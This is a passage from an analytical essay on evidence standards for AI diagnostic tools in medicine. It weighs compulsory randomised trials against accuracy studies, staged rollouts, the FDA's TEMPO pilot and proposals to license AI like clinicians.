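A simple calculation shows what the fourth premise depends on. Let T be the number of years that a trial would delay a tool, and L the number of years that a harmful tool would stay in use if nobody ran a trial. Let p be the probability that the tool helps and B its yearly benefit if it does. Let q be the probability that it harms and H its yearly harm if it does. Requiring a trial prevents an average harm of q × H × L and sacrifices an average benefit of p × B × T, so it is worthwhile when

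q × H × L > p × B × T

Suppose a tool has a 60% chance of helping, a 20% chance of doing equally large harm and a 20% chance of making no difference, and a trial would take three years. The trial is worthwhile if a harmful tool would otherwise stay in use for more than nine years. That is possible, since the wait for the 2015 study of CAD was 17 years. But if monitoring would expose the harm within three years, releasing the tool at once would be better on average.

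If L is no longer than T, the inequality can hold only when the tool's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, in which case a hospital shouldn't buy it anyway. A compulsory trial is therefore useful mainly when bad tools stay in use for a long time, so the fourth premise depends heavily on the third.

The formula assumes that the tool reaches the same number of patients every year. New tools usually spread gradually, so patients lose less benefit from a delay in the early years. Three years after its approval, CAD had reached fewer than one mammogram in twenty, so a three-year trial would have deprived women of very little benefit even if the software had been excellent. A chatbot can reach millions of people in months, which increases both the benefit lost by waiting and the harm done if the chatbot is bad.

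Delay does the most harm to patients who have no doctor. The Cicero Institute, a policy group that drafts bills for American states, makes this point in *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), which calls shortages and waiting times "present harms, not hypothetical ones". This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts only the harms of acting. But a shortage of doctors raises B only if the tool does what a doctor would have done, which a trial would test.

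### Objections to requiring trials

#### The model will be out of date

Developers often replace a model before its trial results are published. All three models in the British experiment with members of the public were old by the time it was published. If every update needed a new trial, no hospital could use a current model.

A regulator could avoid this by requiring a trial of the product and only an accuracy test for each update. Much of what a trial reveals is how people respond to the model. Kenyan clinical officers often followed only part of the advice in AI Consult's red alerts, and they might well respond the same way to a more accurate model in the same pop-up. This argument is weaker when an update changes how the tool behaves, for instance by making it much more cautious, because staff may start ignoring it. Researchers could also keep one trial running and add new versions to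 it, though each version would then have fewer patients.

#### Rare outcomes need huge trials

Suppose that treatment fails in 2.0% of patients and a tool would cut this to 1.6%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive result to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. With rates of 0.020 and 0.016, the formula gives about 17,300 patients per group.

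A trial needs more patients if researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With 94 patients per clinician, the average in the Kenyan trial, and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, researchers would have to multiply the number of patients by 1 + 93 × 0.01, or 1.93. Each group would then need about 33,400 patients. The researchers behind AI Consult have estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

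Few start-ups could pay for such a trial if staff had to phone every patient, but it would be far cheaper if the outcomes came from existing records, as they did in the CAD study. The Swedish screening trial randomised more than 100,000 women within an ordinary screening programme. Researchers can also reduce the number of patients needed by choosing a more common outcome. Detecting a fall from 20% to 16%, which is the same proportional improvement, takes only about 1,440 patients per group before any allowance for clustering.

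An effect that takes a large trial to detect can still matter. Cutting failures from 2.0% to 1.6% would prevent 4,000 failures among a million patients. But a trial that large makes no sense for a tool that will only ever serve a few thousand people, and a universal trial requirement would keep such a tool off the market.

#### Doctors already make many mistakes

In the earlier Kenyan study, reviewers found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without AI Consult. It seems like a double standard to accept that error rate but demand proof that software works.

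The errors show that care could be better, but not that a particular tool will improve it. Radiologists without CAD missed about one cancer in eight, and CAD didn't reduce that rate. The objection does hold against anyone who expects a tool to be nearly free of errors. A fair trial compares the tool with the care patients would otherwise get, however poor that care is.

#### Patients use chatbots anyway

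The Cicero Institute argues that people will use AI for health care whatever legislators do, so the only choice is whether they use it inside or outside the health system. A long wait for approved tools could push patients towards untested products.

This argument has some merit, and it affects what a trial should compare. If most patients would otherwise ask a general chatbot, a trial that compares an approved tool with no help will produce misleading results. But people's use of chatbots is weak evidence that chatbots help them, and the British experiment found no such benefit. A hospital also lends authority to a chatbot it offers, so patients may follow the chatbot's advice more readily than the same advice from an app on their phone.

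#### Doctors are licensed, not trialled

States let new doctors practise on the strength of examinations and years of supervised work, without first testing each doctor in a randomised trial. Several proposals would treat AI the same way.

The comparison between LLMs and doctors fails in two ways. First, a doctor who has passed the examinations can usually also take a history and notice that a patient looks ill, but an LLM can score well on written cases and still fail when a patient leaves out the important symptom. Second, a doctor who misunderstands a disease harms their own patients, while a flaw in a model affects every hospital that uses it. A trial of a model is therefore more valuable than a trial of any one doctor. It is also easier to run, because a hospital can switch software on and off at random.

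### Genin and Grote on what trials can miss

Some critics accept that trials are necessary but doubt that the usual kind is good enough. In their philosophical critique *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, Genin and Grote (2021) assume that random assignment is needed for an unbiased estimate of a tool's average effect. They argue that it isn't sufficient, because much can go wrong after assignment.

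One problem is that doctors differ. If six doctors take part, three senior and three junior, and three are randomly assigned the tool, there is a one-in-ten chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group. Experience also changes how doctors respond to AI. Genin and Grote cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which junior doctors gained a lot from AI and senior doctors gained little. Confident senior doctors who changed their minds to agree with the AI tended to end up with the wrong diagnosis.

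Genin and Grote therefore prefer to randomise each pairing of a doctor with a patient, so that every doctor works both with and without the tool. The Kenyan researchers randomised the officers instead, so that those who had learned from AI Consult would not treat patients in the comparison group. Randomising by patient suits a tool that only marks images, but a tool that clinicians learn from probably calls for randomising by clinician, with far more than six clinicians.

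Doctors may also try harder because they know researchers are comparing them with a machine. Genin and Grote call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill and died. Drug trials control for expectations by giving some patients a placebo, but it is hard to hide from doctors whether they have AI help. One colonoscopy trial tried to hide this with a sham program that marked bubbles and folds instead of growths. Genin and Grote object that the sham distracted doctors in the comparison group, which exaggerated the AI's benefit and exposed patients to needless risk. They suggest having a hidden human expert supply the marks for that group and adding a third group that gets no help.

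Leaving some patients out of the analysis can also distort a trial's results. When Google tried its retinal reader in 11 Thai clinics, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, often because of poor lighting, and staff asked those patients to return another day. The project was not a randomised trial, but if it had been, counting only completed readings would have over-represented patients at well-equipped clinics and made the tool look better than it was. Researchers can guard against this by also analysing everyone they assigned to the tool, including those it never assessed.

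The results of a short trial may not last, either, because doctors are still learning what the tool does well and may be unusually alert. Later they may ignore it or rely on it too much, and junior doctors who train with it may never gain the skill to question it. Genin and Grote want longer trials that track how the effect changes over time. They also want researchers to combine statistics with observation of doctors at work to find out how the tool changed decisions.

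These arguments are reasons to run better trials, and most would apply with more force to a study without random assignment. But they do weaken the idea that passing a trial once is enough. A positive result from six enthusiastic specialists over eight weeks would satisfy a simple legal requirement, but a rural hospital would learn very little from it about how the product would work there.

### Asking for less than a full trial

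#### Relying on earlier trials of treatment

In a 2006 paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Lord, Irwig and Simes explained when accuracy is enough to evaluate a new test without a new trial. If the test finds the same patients as the old one but is safer or gives fewer false positives, doctors already know from treatment trials how treatment affects those patients. A more sensitive test also finds patients the old one missed, so accuracy is enough only if the treatment trials included people like them or there is good reason to think they respond the same way.

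By this rule, software that detects the same grade of retinopathy as a specialist needs an accuracy study and some assurance that patients will be treated. Software that finds breast cancers too small for radiologists to see needs a trial, because the benefit of treating such cancers is uncertain. An alarm that flags sepsis hours before doctors would suspect it also needs a trial. The rule is harder to apply to an LLM that can identify hundreds of diseases, because the need for a trial may differ from one disease to the next.

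The rule also depends on what an accuracy study counts as the disease. *Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) discusses how to choose target conditions relevant to clinical practice. For example, a breast screening study that counts every cancer equally does not account for overdiagnosis.

#### Linking separate studies

When no single study follows patients from test to recovery, analysts can calculate the benefit by combining results from several studies. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Ordinary care finds 14 of them, and a tool would find 18. If doctors treat three of the four extra patients, and treatment prevents a serious complication in one of every three patients treated, the tool prevents one complication per 1,000 patients. Analysts then subtract the harm to people with false positive results.

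Estimating a tool's benefit without a new trial would require an accuracy study in the intended patients, a study of what clinicians do with the output, and trials of the treatment. This is much cheaper than a new trial because the treatment trials have often been done already. But the estimates are multiplied together, so if each of the three is 20% too high, the result is 73% too high. The estimate of how doctors respond is usually the weakest, and CAD's supporters got it wrong.

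#### Turning the rollout into a trial

A hospital group that plans to install a tool in 20 clinics over ten months can draw lots for the order. Clinics still waiting serve as the comparison group, and every clinic gets the tool eventually unless the early results are bad. The American stroke centres that started using their alert software at different times followed a similar plan.

This approach answers much of the objection about delay because no clinic waits longer than it otherwise would have. The developer would first show that the tool is accurate, preferably in a silent trial. The hospital would choose the outcome measure in advance and remove the tool if patients did worse. The weakness is that other conditions also change over the ten months. A flu season that arrives after half the clinics have switched can look like an effect of the software, so the analysis has to compare clinics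 within the same period. Time-limited clearances of the kind Lee and colleagues suggest would give companies a reason to cooperate.

#### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets selected companies supply a device before the FDA has authorised it, as part of a Medicare programme for chronic disease. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot is open only to American manufacturers and covers a few conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not have the potential for serious risk. The agency expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas.

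Companies selected for follow-up can submit safety data, reasons to expect a benefit, goals for patient outcomes and a plan for analysing them. They then collect data while patients use the device, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation eventually. The agency may waive its usual rules on research consent, but according to the law firm Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, the organisations treating the patients must still obtain enhanced consent.

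Dexcom became the first company to join FDA's TEMPO pilot in July 2026, with a glucose-monitoring programme. The programme's intended uses include helping to screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes, so the pilot covers some diagnosis as well as treatment. FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices are effective for these uses. Four companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*.

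The pilot allows use before evidence, but only where mistakes are unlikely to do serious damage, which is a sensible place to try it. The FDA does not ask for a comparison group, and without one, a company could report an improvement in patients' blood sugar that would have happened anyway. The FDA has also raised the idea of accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards for generative AI in general.

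#### Licensing AI like a clinician

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2025 that regulators should treat generative AI like a human clinician. In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a national licensing office. Bergman told Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, that an AI model would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in a particular clinic, where clinicians would supervise it and review its cases. A successful model would get a licence for a defined range of tasks, renewable every year or two.

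Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard proposed something similar, which they describe as an oversight mechanism rather than regulation (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Chevon Rariy, who sits on an FDA advisory committee, welcomed the idea but told Craven that exhausted clinicians can't realistically check every output.

The supervised period is the most valuable part of these plans, since today's models could pass the examinations easily. It would reveal unsafe advice and awkward handovers. But reviewers who approve a tool's answers judge whether those answers look right, and without a comparison group they can't tell whether patients are doing better. Bergman also wants hospitals to measure outcomes in their own patients, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

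The Cicero Institute's model law is more permissive. A new AI service that needs a licence would get a provisional one for two years, and a full licence if it matched or exceeded human benchmarks. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, with a possible 30-day extension for ethical review. If the state missed the deadline, the company could get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. The state could cap the number of patients during the provisional period, but the cap would not apply to several groups with a doctor's referral or attestation, including anyone living in an area short of health professionals.

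Under the model law, AI that only offers advice needs no licence for preventive care or for chronic and non-critical conditions, even if the advice goes directly to patients. This is awkward for diagnosis, because a patient with a headache may not know whether the condition is critical until someone has diagnosed it. The law classifies a condition by how it appears at the time, which protects companies from being judged in hindsight but doesn't protect a patient whose dangerous illness looks ordinary. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a version as a member's draft. According to ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, such drafts become official policy only after its legislators approve them.

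#### What each position would demand

| Position | What a diagnostic tool needs first | Are patients' results compared with and without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory trial | A randomised trial | Yes, before routine use |
| Lord, Irwig and Simes | Accuracy, if treatment trials cover the patients it finds | Only if they do not |
| Linked evidence | Accuracy, clinicians' responses and the effect of treatment, from separate studies | By calculation |
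| Trial during rollout | Accuracy, then a random order of clinics | Yes, while use spreads |
| TEMPO | Safety data and a reasonable expectation of benefit | Not necessarily |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Examination scores and a supervised period | Not necessarily |
| Cicero Institute | Nothing for much advice, otherwise a provisional licence | Against human benchmarks |

A program that reads eye photographs could satisfy most of these positions with a good accuracy study and a check that patients reach a specialist, so the choice between them matters fairly little. The positions disagree sharply about an LLM that suggests diagnoses to a family doctor. The Cicero Institute would let it operate without a licence as long as the doctor makes the decisions. Lord, Irwig and Simes's rule would have to be applied separately to each disease the LLM might find earlier than a doctor would. A hospital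 group could avoid much of that work by switching the LLM on at its clinics in random order and recording which patients came back sicker.
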